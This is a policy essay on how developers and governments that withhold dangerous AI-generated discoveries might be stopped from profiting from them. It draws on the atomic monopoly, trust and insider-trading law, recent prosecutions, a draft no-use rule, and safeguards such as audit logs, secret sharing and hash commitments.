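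Britain already had some of the knowledge the United States was withholding. About two dozen scientists from the British team had worked at Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed, and they remembered a good deal. But the Americans had kept them out of the plants that produced plutonium, so Britain had to work out much of that process again. In January 1947 a small group of ministers secretly decided to build a British bomb, and Britain tested one in October 1952. The United States resumed full cooperation in 1958, when Britain had its own hydrogen bomb and needed the help much less. Klaus Fuchs, one of the scientists on the British team, had been giving the secrets to the Soviet Union, which already had much of what it needed by the time the law cut Britain off.

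Partners in a withholding arrangement could lose access in the same way Britain did. Britain had contributed people and ideas and had promises from the president, but the secret plants and files were in the United States, and Congress could close them to foreigners. The US government did something similar in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to keep its newest models from all foreign nationals. A secret promise of access is especially weak because the legislature can break it without knowing it exists. Losing access gave Britain another reason to build its own bomb, so a law meant to keep the secret in one country may have helped to create a third nuclear power.

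### What an oracle would change

The atomic bomb was mostly one secret, but an oracle's owner can get new secrets as the old ones lose their value. The owner could also ask the oracle how to use the lead, which resources to buy and how close rivals are to catching up. Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, had to guess at the Soviet project's progress because American intelligence had no agents in the Soviet Union.

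A nuclear weapon is mainly useful for destroying things or threatening to, and a threat works only if the other side knows about it. Most withheld answers are useful without any threat. A state that can read its rivals' messages does not need them to back down, and a company with a cheaper process earns more. So the finding that nuclear threats rarely succeed is good evidence against the idea that an oracle's owner could dictate terms to everyone else, but it does not show that withheld answers give little power.

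Using withheld knowledge secretly also gives outsiders no warning that they need to catch up. Stalin started his crash programme because the world had seen what the atomic bomb could do. Outsiders who don't know that somebody has broken their cipher have no reason to hurry, so κ may stay low as long as the holder is discreet.

Other differences make lasting control harder. Building a bomb took a huge industry, so the Soviet Union needed four years even with stolen plans, whereas many withheld answers would fit in an email. Only the Soviet Union had both the motive and the resources to break the atomic monopoly quickly, but in 2026 two American companies separately found cryptographic weaknesses within months of each other, with Chinese laboratories not far behind. An oracle's owner would therefore probably need to control something slower to copy than knowledge. Computing power is the obvious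 candidate, but like uranium, it may be scarce at first and much less so once everyone wants it. A government could also create a monopoly by taking over all the laboratories in its territory, leaving only foreign ones as rivals.

The bomb's visibility also helped to restrain the United States. In November 1950, during the Korean War, Truman gave reporters the impression that General Douglas MacArthur might decide whether to use atomic weapons. There was an outcry, and within days the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington to make sure that the decision would stay with the president. The McMahon Act had kept atomic secrets from Attlee's government for four years, but he could object because he knew that the bomb existed and what it did. Allies could not question who controls the use of withheld AI-generated knowledge if they did not know that it existed.

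## Legal rules against profiting from secret knowledge

Outsiders cannot object to the use of a discovery they have never heard of, so somebody else has to restrain its holders. A no-use rule would let the holders keep the secret but not profit from it. Courts and legislatures have already written similar rules for trustees, investors with inside information, patent examiners and, to a lesser extent, weapons inspectors.

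### Trustees who had to give up an honest profit

The strictest rule comes from English trust law. A *trustee* looks after property for someone else, the *beneficiary*. In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held a lease on the profits of Romford market for a child. When the lease ran out, the landlord refused to renew it for the child because a child would be hard to hold to its terms, so the trustee took the new lease himself. Lord King, the Lord Chancellor, made him give it up along with the profits. He admitted it might seem hard that the trustee was "the only person of all mankind who might not have the lease". But he thought that if trustees could keep a lease whenever a landlord refused to renew it for the beneficiary, few beneficiaries would get a renewal. A reviewer who could profit from withheld answers would be similarly tempted to withhold them.

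In *Boardman v Phipps* (1966), a family trust owned 8,000 of the 30,000 shares in a struggling textile company. Tom Boardman, the trust's solicitor, and Tom Phipps, one of its beneficiaries, learned a great deal about the company while acting for the trust and decided that its shares were underpriced. The trust had no power to buy more, so the two men bought most of the others with their own money and reorganized the company. They made about £75,000, and the trust made about £47,000 on the shares it already had. Both men had acted honestly, but the House of Lords ruled, by three votes to two, that they had to hand over their profit, minus generous pay for their work. They could have kept it only if they had first obtained properly informed consent.

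American courts have used the same remedy against a holder of state secrets. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without first submitting it to the agency, as he had promised. In 1980 the Supreme Court gave the government all his profits from the book, even though the government had not claimed the book contained classified information.

The rule is easy to apply because the court does not have to decide whether the trustee meant harm or whether anyone lost money. But it relies on beneficiaries who can ask to see the trust's accounts, and people have no equivalent way to check on an answer withheld by those who control an AI.

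### Insider trading

American law on insider trading is less strict, because it punishes deception rather than profit itself. In 1988, the British company Grand Metropolitan hired a Minneapolis law firm to help it take over Pillsbury, an American food company. James O'Hagan, a partner in the firm, did no work on the deal, but he bought Pillsbury shares and options before the announcement and made more than $4.3 million. He owed Pillsbury's shareholders no duty, because his firm represented Grand Metropolitan. In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), the Supreme Court held that he had still committed fraud by secretly using information that belonged to his firm and its client.

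The offence lies in deceiving the source of the information, so the Court said that someone who tells the source about a planned trade does not commit this kind of fraud. This rule leaves a large gap for withheld knowledge. A developer whose oracle discovers the faulty brakes owes the car manufacturer no duty and is itself the source of the information. It could probably bet against the manufacturer's shares, and let its staff do the same, without breaking this rule. MedSec and Muddy Waters were in much the same position when they bet against St. Jude Medical.

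The STOCK Act of 2012 made clear that insider-trading law covers members of Congress, their staff, federal officials and judges, who owe a duty of confidence to the government and the public. Members and senior officials must also report most trades worth more than $1,000 within 45 days, and the usual fee for a late report is $200. In early 2020 several senators sold shares around the time of coronavirus briefings. The Justice Department investigated but charged none of them. It is hard to prove that a senator sold because of a private briefing when newspapers were also reporting the outbreak.

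### Patent examiners and weapons inspectors

Staff at the US patent office read about inventions before the public can. The law reproduced in the USPTO's *Restrictions on Current and Former Office Employees Regarding Patent Matters* makes all officers and employees "incapable" of applying for a patent, or of acquiring an interest in one except by inheritance, while they work there and for one year afterwards. The ban applies whether or not they use what they read. They also cannot claim a *priority date*, which decides who was first, from before the end of that year. An examiner who leaves on January 1, 2027, can apply for a patent a year later, but will rank behind anyone who files for the same invention in 2027.

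This rule depends only on a person's job, so nobody has to prove what an examiner knew. Patent records are also public and list names. An examiner can still pass an idea to a friend, and this law does not stop examiners from buying shares in the inventor's company.

International weapons inspectors also see valuable secrets, such as how a chemical plant makes its products. The International Atomic Energy Agency's statute forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets they learn on duty. Inspectors for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after their employment ends. Both rules mainly restrict disclosure, but a former inspector who joins a chemical company might steer it away from an approach that failed elsewhere without telling anyone why. The United Nations' staff regulations go further and forbid employees to use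 knowledge from their work for private gain.

| Rule | Who must obey | What it forbids | What triggers it | How breaches come to light | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English trust law | Trustees, and others acting for a trust | Keeping a profit made through the position | Information or an opportunity that came through the trust | Beneficiaries check the accounts and sue | Handing over the profit |
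| US insider-trading law | Anyone who owes the source a duty of confidence | Secretly trading securities on the information | Awareness of important information that is not public | Regulators study trades made before big price moves | Up to 20 years in prison, plus up to three times the profit in civil penalties |
| STOCK Act | Congress, federal officials and judges | The same, with government information | The same | Journalists and regulators read the trade reports | The same, plus $200 for a late report |
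| US patent office rule | All officers and employees | Applying for or acquiring patents | Having the job, or having left within a year | Names appear in public patent records | No valid right to the patent |
| Inspectors' duties | Nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors | Disclosing confidential information | Learning it on duty | Inspected states complain, or the agency investigates | Discipline, and for serious OPCW breaches a loss of immunity from prosecution |

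A penalty that only takes away the profit does little to deter a dishonest person. Suppose someone gains *G* by breaking a rule and has a probability *q* of getting caught. If caught, they repay *G* and pay a fine of *k* times *G*. On average they gain

G − q(1 + k)G

which is positive whenever *q* is below 1/(1 + k). Under trust law *k* is 0, so cheating pays unless detection is certain. With a fine of three times the profit, it pays if the chance of detection is below 25%. If only one breach in 100 comes to light, the fine would have to be 99 times the profit. Prison changes the calculation, but a judge can send someone to prison only after an investigator has found a breach.

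### A law that lets the government use what it suppresses

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, by contrast, a US defence agency can have the patent office order an inventor to keep an invention secret if the agency thinks that publishing the patent application would harm national security. The order lasts up to a year, but the government can renew it indefinitely. An inventor who publishes anyway can lose the right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years. About 6,000 orders were in force in 2022.

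The government may use the invention while the order keeps it secret. The inventor can claim compensation for that use and for any damage the order causes. If the two sides disagree, the agency can pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest of the claim. But the inventor has to prove an actual loss, which is difficult for someone who was not allowed to show the invention to customers.

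The act compensates the inventor but not outsiders, who may pay more for a product or go without it. It also takes effect only when someone applies for a patent. If the developer of the cheaper chemical process applied for one, the government could suppress the application and use the process in its own plants. A developer that wants to keep the process as a trade secret would not apply.

Public protest can sometimes limit the government's power to keep inventions secret. In 1978 the NSA had secrecy orders placed on an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and on a voice scrambler designed by a group of inventors in Seattle. Both orders became public, and the government withdrew them within months. Davida could protest because he had made the invention himself, but if a company's oracle produced the withheld answer, there might be no independent inventor to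 complain.

### A person cannot stop knowing something

A company cannot take back what a departing employee remembers. In 1994 William Redmond, a PepsiCo manager who knew the company's plans for sports drinks, accepted a job at Quaker, which made the rival drink Gatorade. Redmond promised not to reveal any secrets. The court did not think that was enough, because without an "uncanny ability to compartmentalize information" he would inevitably rely on what he knew when making decisions. It barred him from the new job for about six months.

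California, where many leading AI companies have their headquarters, rejects this reasoning. Its courts punish trade secret theft, but they will not keep an employee from a new job merely because that employee knows a secret. This rule helps ideas spread between companies, but it also prevents a company from using the PepsiCo remedy against a Californian researcher who has read a withheld answer.

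The two main ways to stop people profiting from secret knowledge are to ban trading *because of* a secret and to ban trading *while aware of* it. Suppose a reviewer reads the proof about the brakes on Tuesday and sells shares in the manufacturer on Wednesday. She says she needed the money for a house, and letters from her estate agent support this. If the law bans only trading because of the secret, prosecutors have to show that the house was not her real reason for selling, though it may have been one of two reasons. If the law bans trading while aware of the secret, they need only the records of when she opened the file and when she sold.

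In the 1990s, American appeals courts disagreed about whether insider trading requires using inside information or only knowingly possessing it. One court thought knowing possession should be enough, because information "can not lay idle in the human brain". Two others required use, though one would presume use if the person had traded while possessing the information. In 2000, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, chose awareness as the test. Under its Rule 10b5-1, a person trades "on the basis of" inside information if they were aware of it when they bought or sold.

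A ban on all trading while aware of secret information would also punish people who had decided to sell before they learned it. Rule 10b5-1 therefore lets them carry out a written plan that they made before they knew the secret. Executives soon found ways to benefit from this exception. In a 2009 study, Alan Jagolinzer found that insiders' planned sales tended to come before bad news about their companies and did better than sales by colleagues without plans. Since 2023, directors and officers have generally had to wait at least 90 days after making a plan before trading under it.

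Even an awareness rule does not cover people who profit by not trading. A reviewer who was about to buy shares in the car manufacturer can read the proof and change her mind. She avoids a loss because of what she knows, but there is no transaction to investigate.

Awareness is also a poor test for withheld answers because the restriction may never end. An investor who knows about a takeover can trade again soon after the announcement, but a body that withholds an answer may never announce it. A cryptographer who has read how to break a cipher will still know in ten years, so a strict awareness rule could keep her out of cryptography for the rest of her career. Few good cryptographers would agree to review anything on those terms.

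### Do information barriers work?

One department of a bank often holds secrets about a company whose shares another department trades. Banks try to keep those secrets from the traders with *information barriers*, which include separate offices and files, and rules about who may talk to whom. American brokers adopted them widely after a 1968 case against Merrill Lynch. Merrill's underwriting staff had learned that Douglas Aircraft's earnings would be very poor, and the firm told some large clients, who sold their shares before the public found out. Rule 10b5-1 now lets a firm trade in a company whose secrets some of its staff know, if the person who decided to trade did not know them and the firm had reasonable barriers.

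The evidence that these barriers work is mixed. *Institutional Stock Trading on Loan Market Information* (Ivashina and Sun, 2011) studied investment firms that also lent to companies. Lenders receive private information when a company renegotiates a loan. Firms that took part in a renegotiation later traded that company's shares, and their trades outperformed other managers' by about 5.4% a year. *Investment Banks as Insiders and the Market for Corporate Control* (Bodnaruk, Massa and Simonov, 2009) found that financial groups advising on a takeover tended to buy shares in the target before the announcement.

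By contrast, *Examining the Dark Side of Financial Markets* (Griffin, Shu and Topaloglu, 2012) examined trading before takeovers and other important announcements and found no sign that banks' clients, or the banks' own brokerage arms, traded on what the advisory departments knew. The paper concluded that institutions are reluctant to use inside information in ways that others can trace. All three studies looked for leaks in trading patterns, and a profitable pattern might partly reflect skill. Together, though, they suggest that barriers work best when an investigator could easily connect the secret to the trade.

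An AI company would probably find it harder to maintain such barriers than a bank. The few researchers who can judge a withheld answer about AI or mathematics may also be the ones who would use it, so the company could not split the two jobs between departments. Many staff also use the same internal AI systems. If one of those systems can search the withheld file, it could reveal the answer to someone who never asked to see it.

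### What prosecutors can already reach

Several cases from 2026 show that American law covers more than shares. Robinhood, an online broker, moved the prices of cryptocurrency tokens when it announced that customers could soon buy them. Prosecutors charged two of its engineers, Hefu Chai and Huaisong Xiang, with trading on confidential plans for the announcements. According to The Block's *DOJ charges Robinhood former engineers with front-running crypto listings on Hyperliquid* (2026), they allegedly made more than $50,000 each. They bet on the tokens without owning them by using *perpetual futures*, contracts that follow a token's price and have no expiry date. They traded on Hyperliquid, a decentralized exchange that Robinhood did not run.

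Xiang pleaded guilty to wire fraud on November 16 and agreed to forfeit $125,523, according to NewsBTC's *Former Robinhood Engineer Pleads Guilty to Trading Crypto Listings Through Hyperliquid* (2026). A judge will sentence him in February 2027. His plea does not settle the case against Chai. The charges did not depend on whether the tokens counted as shares, because they alleged that the engineers took information belonging to their employer. The Justice Department had used a similar theory against Ishan Wahi, a Coinbase manager who told associates which tokens the exchange was about to list. Wahi admitted conspiracy to commit wire fraud, according to *Former Coinbase Insider Pleads Guilty In First-Ever Cryptocurrency Insider Trading Case*. An AI company employee who had bet against bitcoin before the encryption warnings of December 2026 would have been in a similar position.

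Employees of technology companies can also bet on their own employer's announcements. In May 2026 prosecutors accused Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, of using internal Google data to make about $1.2 million on the betting site Polymarket. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that the software tool he used had a banner reading "Google Confidential" in red, and that he had certified that he understood the company's confidentiality policies (*Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). The same office charged two Volkswagen engineers with insider trading, alleging that they made more than $300,000 from secret plans for a joint venture with the carmaker Rivian (*Two Auto Engineers Charged With Insider Trading*).

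The closest case to that of a government insider with withheld knowledge is the prosecution of Gannon Van Dyke, a special forces soldier who helped plan the January 2026 American raid that captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. The Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit* alleges that he made 13 bets totalling about $33,000 on Polymarket and won about $410,000. He then allegedly asked the site to delete his account, falsely saying he had lost access to his email. He has pleaded not guilty.

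Van Dyke had signed agreements not to "divulge, publish, or reveal" secrets, and betting does not obviously do any of those things. But since 2010 American law has forbidden federal employees to use confidential government information for personal gain in the futures and swaps markets. Lawyers call this the Eddie Murphy rule, after a film about traders who try to profit from a stolen government crop report. Van Dyke's lawyers argue that his bets were gambling, not swaps, and that the government cannot identify a victim. Fisher (2026) reported in *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet* that the judge seemed sceptical. She thought the core of the alleged crime was an official's use of confidential information, and that the swap was "just part of it".

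Prosecutors argued in August that profiting from information one has promised to keep confidential is an old kind of fraud (ABC News, *Soldier charged over Polymarket trades seeks dismissal*, 2026). On December 1, six days before the trial was due to start, they asked the court to stop Van Dyke from claiming that betting on military secrets was "common" (Deese, *DOJ seeks to limit soldier's defense over Maduro raid bets*, 2026). If the claim is true, the chance of getting caught has been low, and by the calculation above even a large fine would have deterred few people.

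### What the law misses

These prosecutions mostly treat a secret as property stolen from its owner, which may not suit an answer withheld for safety. Nathaniel Chastain, a manager at the digital art marketplace OpenSea, bought items just before he featured them on its home page. An appeals court threw out his conviction in 2025 because the judge had not told the jury that the information must have commercial value to the company. A laboratory that finds a fault in another firm's brakes, and does not plan to sell or use the finding, might struggle to show that the finding has such value. Another appeals ruling, in *United States v. Blaszczak* (2022), held that a health agency's confidential plans for future payment rates were not property for the purposes of wire fraud. A court might treat the date of a planned government warning the same way. The Eddie Murphy rule fills part of this gap,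 but it covers only government information and certain markets.

Research guided by a known answer is much harder to detect than a bet. If a chemist knows a certain catalyst works, she can propose a series of sensible experiments that happens to include it, and her notebooks will show an ordinary discovery. She can also save years by skipping approaches she knows will fail, which leaves no record.

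One American rule limits how prosecutors can benefit from knowledge they are not allowed to use. A prosecutor can force a witness to testify by promising not to use the testimony, or anything derived from it, against that witness. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court required the prosecution to prove that its evidence came from an independent source. When Oliver North, a White House aide, testified to Congress under the same protection in 1987 about secret arms sales to Iran, prosecutors sealed the evidence they already had and avoided news of his testimony. A jury convicted him, but the prosecution ultimately failed because an appeals court set the convictions aside in 1990. Other witnesses had followed North's testimony, and it might have influenced what they said.

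It worked because a judge could exclude evidence that a government needed in court. An intelligence agency that reads a foreign diplomat's messages does not need a court to accept them. The US government can choose to limit its use of a software flaw under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, but an outsider cannot sue to enforce a promise that the government never published.

International courts can occasionally restrain a state. In December 2013 Australian agents raided the office of a lawyer who was advising East Timor in a dispute with Australia over undersea gas, and took documents. The International Court of Justice ordered Australia to keep the documents sealed and to ensure that nobody used them to East Timor's disadvantage. Australia returned them in 2015. East Timor could sue because it knew what it had lost and Australia had accepted the court's jurisdiction. A state whose cipher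 had been secretly broken would not know of its loss, and some states do not accept the court's general jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its acceptance in the 1980s.

States can also misuse an international body without its consent. The Washington Post reported in 1999 that American intelligence services had put eavesdropping equipment in the monitoring system of the United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq without the inspectors' knowledge. The inspectors could have followed every confidentiality rule and still helped the United States, one of their sponsors, to spy.

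### The White House Accord and the companies' own policies

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company must monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and have a committee of independent directors oversee all of this.

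No account of the accord mentions a no-use rule. The four layers cover what a model might do, not what people do with its discoveries, so a company could pass every audit and still trade on a withheld answer or build a product from it. The accounts also don't mention any terms for how the government may use what companies tell it, although the president signed the accord himself.

No one could enforce such a rule through the accord as it stands, either. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, points out that the accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The accord does allow for later laws, and the auditors and directors it requires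 could check compliance with a no-use rule if the companies adopted one.

Wired reported in February 2026 that OpenAI forbids its staff to use confidential information for personal gain and had dismissed an employee for using such information on prediction markets. Companies listed on American stock exchanges must also publish their insider-trading policies. These rules restrict how employees use a company's secrets, but they do not stop the company from using the secrets itself.

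The main safety policies are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. They describe how each company tests its models for dangerous abilities and what protections it adds. None is known to restrict how the company profits from discoveries it withholds.

### A draft no-use rule

A withholding body could combine the more successful parts of these laws in a rule such as this:

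1. **People covered.** The rule applies to everyone who has read a withheld answer or knows what product, material or system it concerns. It also applies to the developer, the sponsor and any agency the body briefs.
2. **Trading.** Members and staff of the body may own only broad investment funds until a year after they leave, whatever they have read. The developer and the sponsor may not trade in anything whose price the answer is likely to affect.
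3. **Other uses.** Nobody covered may use the answer to manufacture, patent, attack or spy, or help others to do so. Neither the body nor the developer can give permission.
4. **Protection.** Anyone covered may use the answer to repair a danger or keep people safe, but must report this to the body immediately.
5. **Research.** The developer gives an outside auditor a sealed, dated copy of its related research as soon as it finds the answer. If it later announces a result that the answer would have made easier to reach, it must prove that it reached the result independently.
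6. **Checks.** The auditor keeps a record of who read each answer and when, and can inspect members' investment accounts and the developer's related products.
7. **Penalties.** Anyone who breaks the rule hands over the entire gain, even if they acted honestly and nobody lost money. They also pay a fine of three times the gain and lose access to withheld answers.
8. **End.** The restrictions on an answer end when it becomes public.

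Like the rule for patent office employees, the trading clause depends on a person's job. The body could instead approve trades one at a time, but if it refused to let a member sell shares in a car manufacturer, the member would learn something about that company. The research clause puts the burden of proof on the developer, as *Kastigar* puts it on prosecutors. The ban on permission closes the gap in *O'Hagan*. Contracts could impose most of these rules on members and employees, but common-law courts generally refuse to enforce a contract term that is purely a punishment, so the triple fine would need legislation. Any duty on a government would also need legislation.

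The rule would work quite well against individuals in the case of the broken cipher. Members would own no bitcoin to sell, and the auditor could look for bets against bitcoin. The protection clause would let the developer move its own systems to a safer cipher, but the developer would have to tell the body, which could then ask why its customers were still waiting for the same protection. An intelligence agency might promise not to use the answer to decode messages, but no auditor could inspect its computers without its consent. Violations would almost never be detected, so no realistic fine would deter the agency.

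A factory using the chemical process is much easier to inspect than a codebreaker's computer. The auditor could compare the developer's purchases of raw materials with what the old process would need. If the developer opened a cheaper plant two years later and said that its chemists had found the process themselves, it would have to show how they did it, starting from the sealed research. An honest developer might fail this test because its chemists could not prove what they would have discovered without the answer. The rule also hurts customers, since nobody may make the cheaper product while the process stays secret.

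In the brake example, the rule would stop the developer from betting against the manufacturer, a bet that current law probably allows. It would also bind a staff member who had heard only which manufacturer was affected. The protection clause matters most for a reviewer who drives one of the cars. Without it, she would break the rule by leaving her car at home, since she would be using withheld knowledge for her own benefit. The clause lets her stop driving the car but requires her to report it. The body would then have a written record that its own members consider the cars too dangerous to drive, which would make it very hard to justify not warning everyone else.

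## Limiting what holders can learn and sharing what they gain

A rule against using withheld knowledge does little against people who can break it undetected, such as codebreakers with stored messages. A withholding body can also try to reduce the holders' advantage by letting fewer people see an answer, locking up the text, giving outsiders some of what the holders have, or sharing the money made from the knowledge.

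### Screening answers by machine

Most of what an AI system produces when it searches for discoveries is wrong, and nobody needs to read it. *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Olejnik and Naskrecki, 2026) describes AI agents that proposed attacks on published cryptographic designs and tested them by exact calculation. Almost none of the ideas survived. A human researcher then reviewed the survivors, along with the code needed to reproduce them, and decided which were real breaks, which left eight published designs broken.

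A withholding body could use the same kind of filter to show reviewers only the answers that work. This would save reviewers a lot of reading but remove little privileged access, because the answers that work are the only ones a holder can exploit.

Another filter could screen for dangerous answers. Suppose an oracle gives 10,000 answers a month, ten of them dangerous, and the filter stops nine of those ten and wrongly stops 1% of the rest. If reviewers read all of the roughly 109 stopped answers, they learn nine of the ten dangerous ones. If they read none, about 100 harmless answers are lost, perhaps including one that describes a cheaper drug. As a compromise, the body could read a stopped answer only when the person who asked for it says they badly need it. With 20 such requests, spread evenly across the stopped answers, reviewers would see one or two dangerous answers instead of nine.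 In all three cases, the filter misses the tenth dangerous answer, and whoever asked for it gets it.

### Summaries and fragments

A reviewer can often decide whether to approve an answer without seeing the method it contains. For the broken cipher, the reviewer may need only a summary of what the cipher protects, how much computing the attack needs and how long a replacement would take. A reviewer couldn't use that summary to read a bank's messages, but could still use it to bet against bitcoin. If an AI writes the summary and leaves out the one detail that makes an answer dangerous, the reviewers will approve the answer.

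The body could instead give each reviewer a different part of the text. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat this kind of compartmentalization as the central principle for protecting AI companies' techniques, because it reduces the number of people with complete knowledge. At the two strictest of their five levels of protection, a company might need isolated buildings, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication, and it might need the government's help to do all of this. A company that wants to keep a discovery from its own staff may therefore end up giving the government more access.

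Splitting the text also makes reviewers more likely to miss a danger. Suppose the chemical process has six steps, and an expert would recognise the danger only by seeing two particular steps together. If each reviewer sees only one step, nobody will notice it, and if each sees two, the body needs 15 reviewers to cover every pair. Each reviewer then knows a third of the process, and three with the right parts could reconstruct all of it.

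### Recording every question

If the oracle's operator records each question, who asked it and when, an auditor can look for signs of misuse, such as an executive asking about a withheld cipher two days before selling bitcoin. The operator can make deletions detectable by including in each entry a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the entry before it. Changing an old entry then breaks every later link. If the operator also publishes the newest hash every day, it cannot rebuild the chain without outsiders noticing.

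Logs work best against repeated misuse. An auditor who checks a random 5% of questions has a 64% chance of seeing at least one of 20 improper ones, but only a 5% chance of seeing a single improper one, so a holder who needs only one answer will probably go undetected.

Stix and colleagues recommend that companies decide who may use their most advanced internal systems, and for what, according to need and possibly security clearance. Two internal bodies would enforce these rules through technical monitoring and human review. These rules would help restrain an ambitious researcher, but would do much less to restrain the executives who appoint the members of both bodies and who would find an outside auditor harder to control.

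The log is itself dangerous because the questions in it show where the discoveries are. If it also includes the answers, it is a second copy of everything the body withholds, and the auditor becomes another holder. The operator can reduce this risk by keeping names and times in one file and questions in another, and by requiring the auditor to give a reason before opening the questions file. No log will include questions asked of a stolen copy of the model.

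### Questions that nobody asks

A developer could keep anyone from gaining an edge through its oracle's answers on whole subjects by training it to refuse them or by forbidding staff to ask about them. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved in this direction by promising safeguards against new attacks on ciphers that will cover their internal models as well as their commercial ones.

The same two companies also gave the main argument against stopping altogether. They test their models' cryptographic abilities because finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act, and they argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. If one laboratory refuses to ask its models for weaknesses and its rivals do not, it loses its own advantage, and the public is still exposed to what the rivals learn.

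Banning subjects also fails to catch discoveries that come from innocent questions. The proof about the faulty brakes came from a request to check an engineering file, and a car company might reasonably make such a request every day.

### Splitting the key to a file

Once an answer exists, the body can encrypt the file so that no single person can open it. In *secret sharing*, a method Adi Shamir published in 1979, the body divides the key among several trustees, and at least a set number of them must work together to recover it.

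Suppose the key is the number 7, and any two of three trustees should be able to recover it. All the arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. The body picks a random number, in this case 3, and uses it as the slope of a line:

f(x) = 7 + 3x

Each trustee gets one point on the line:

- Alice gets f(1) = 10.
- Ben gets f(2) = 13, which leaves 2.
- Chloe gets f(3) = 16, which leaves 5.

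The body then deletes the key and the line. Two points determine a line, so any two trustees can rebuild it and find the key, f(0). Alice and Ben subtract their shares to get the slope, 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11. Going back one step from Alice's point gives the key, 10 − 3 = 7. Ben and Chloe get the same slope from 5 − 2 = 3, and going back two steps from Ben's point gives 2 − 6 = −4, which is also 7 modulo 11. Alice and Chloe are two steps apart, so they halve the difference between their shares. That difference is 5 − 10 = −5, or 6 modulo 11, which gives the same slope of 3.

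One share alone reveals nothing about the key. Alice knows that the line has the value 10 at x = 1, but for each of the 11 possible keys there is exactly one slope that fits, so she has no reason to prefer any of them. Real systems replace 11 with a very large prime, and to require three trustees they use a curve with an x² term instead of a line.

Requiring more of the trustees to open a file lowers the risk of a leak but raises the risk of losing the file. The International Association for Cryptologic Research, the professional body for academic cryptographers, split the key to its 2025 election among three trustees and needed all three shares to count the votes. Schneier recounts in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* that one trustee lost his share and the association had to cancel the result. If each trustee has an independent 5% chance of losing a share, a system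 that needs all three shares has a 14% chance of losing the file, while one that needs any two has a 0.7% chance. But if a thief has an independent 5% chance of stealing each share, the system that needs two has a 0.7% chance of leaking the file, compared with 0.0125% for the system that needs all three.

The choice of trustees also matters. If a developer, its government and a foreign research institute hold one share each, and any two shares can open the file, the developer and the government can open it without the institute. Outsiders have the most reason to fear that pair. Requiring all three shares would give the institute a veto, but it would also let any trustee block access during an emergency.

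Secret sharing protects only the file. The researcher who found the answer still remembers it, and whoever controls the oracle can ask again. The body could extend the two-of-three rule to the oracle by requiring two trustees to approve any question on a withheld subject. That would make it harder to get the answer again from the official system, but it would not make it harder to get it from a rival's system.

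### Proving later what a body knew

A withholding body could publish a hash of each withheld file, as Anthropic did for its unpatched flaws. Anyone who later sees the file could then confirm that the body had it when the hash was published. This would make a no-use rule easier to enforce against, for example, a developer that opens a chemical plant using a withheld process and claims to have only just discovered it. But the developer is unlikely to volunteer the file, so an auditor needs a copy or the power to demand one.

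A file's hash does not show that the body had no other files. A dishonest developer could publish hashes of two contradictory files and later open only the convenient one. The contents of short or predictable files are also easy to guess from their hashes. If a file contains only the name of one of 30 car manufacturers, anybody can compute the hashes of all 30 names and see which one matches. The body can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before computing the hash.

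Like a split key, a published hash leaves people's memories and the oracle exactly as they were.

### Google's hidden circuit

In March 2026 Google's quantum computing researchers tried a method that gives outsiders more than a hash does. They had found a more efficient way for a future quantum computer to break the elliptic-curve cryptography that protects bitcoin. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this would take fewer than half a million physical *qubits*, the basic units of a quantum computer, or nearly 20 times fewer than earlier estimates. The researchers published their estimate so that people could plan, but withheld the circuit, the sequence of operations that the computer would carry out.

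To show that the circuit existed, the researchers published a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces a reader that a statement is true without revealing why. They wrote a program that takes the secret circuit and checks that it correctly performs the part of the attack that takes the most computation on 9,000 test inputs. The program generates these inputs from the circuit itself, which makes it very hard to cheat by choosing easy ones. The proof shows that some circuit of the stated size passed the test, and a published hash ties the researchers to that particular circuit. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* adds that the company engaged with the US government before sharing the work.

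Two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits showed in *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) that its researchers could use bugs in Google's program to produce a valid-looking proof of a circuit better than Google's on every measure, even though they had no such circuit. According to Bischoff's *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*, the flawed program would even accept an impossible attack that used none of the main logical operations. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific result still stood.

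The secret lasted about two months, until Schrottenloher (2026) published a complete circuit in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*. That circuit needed about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and up to 10% fewer of the most resource-intensive operations. Bischoff says the secret lasted only a few days, but Craig Gidney, who found Google's method, says it ended with Schrottenloher's paper.

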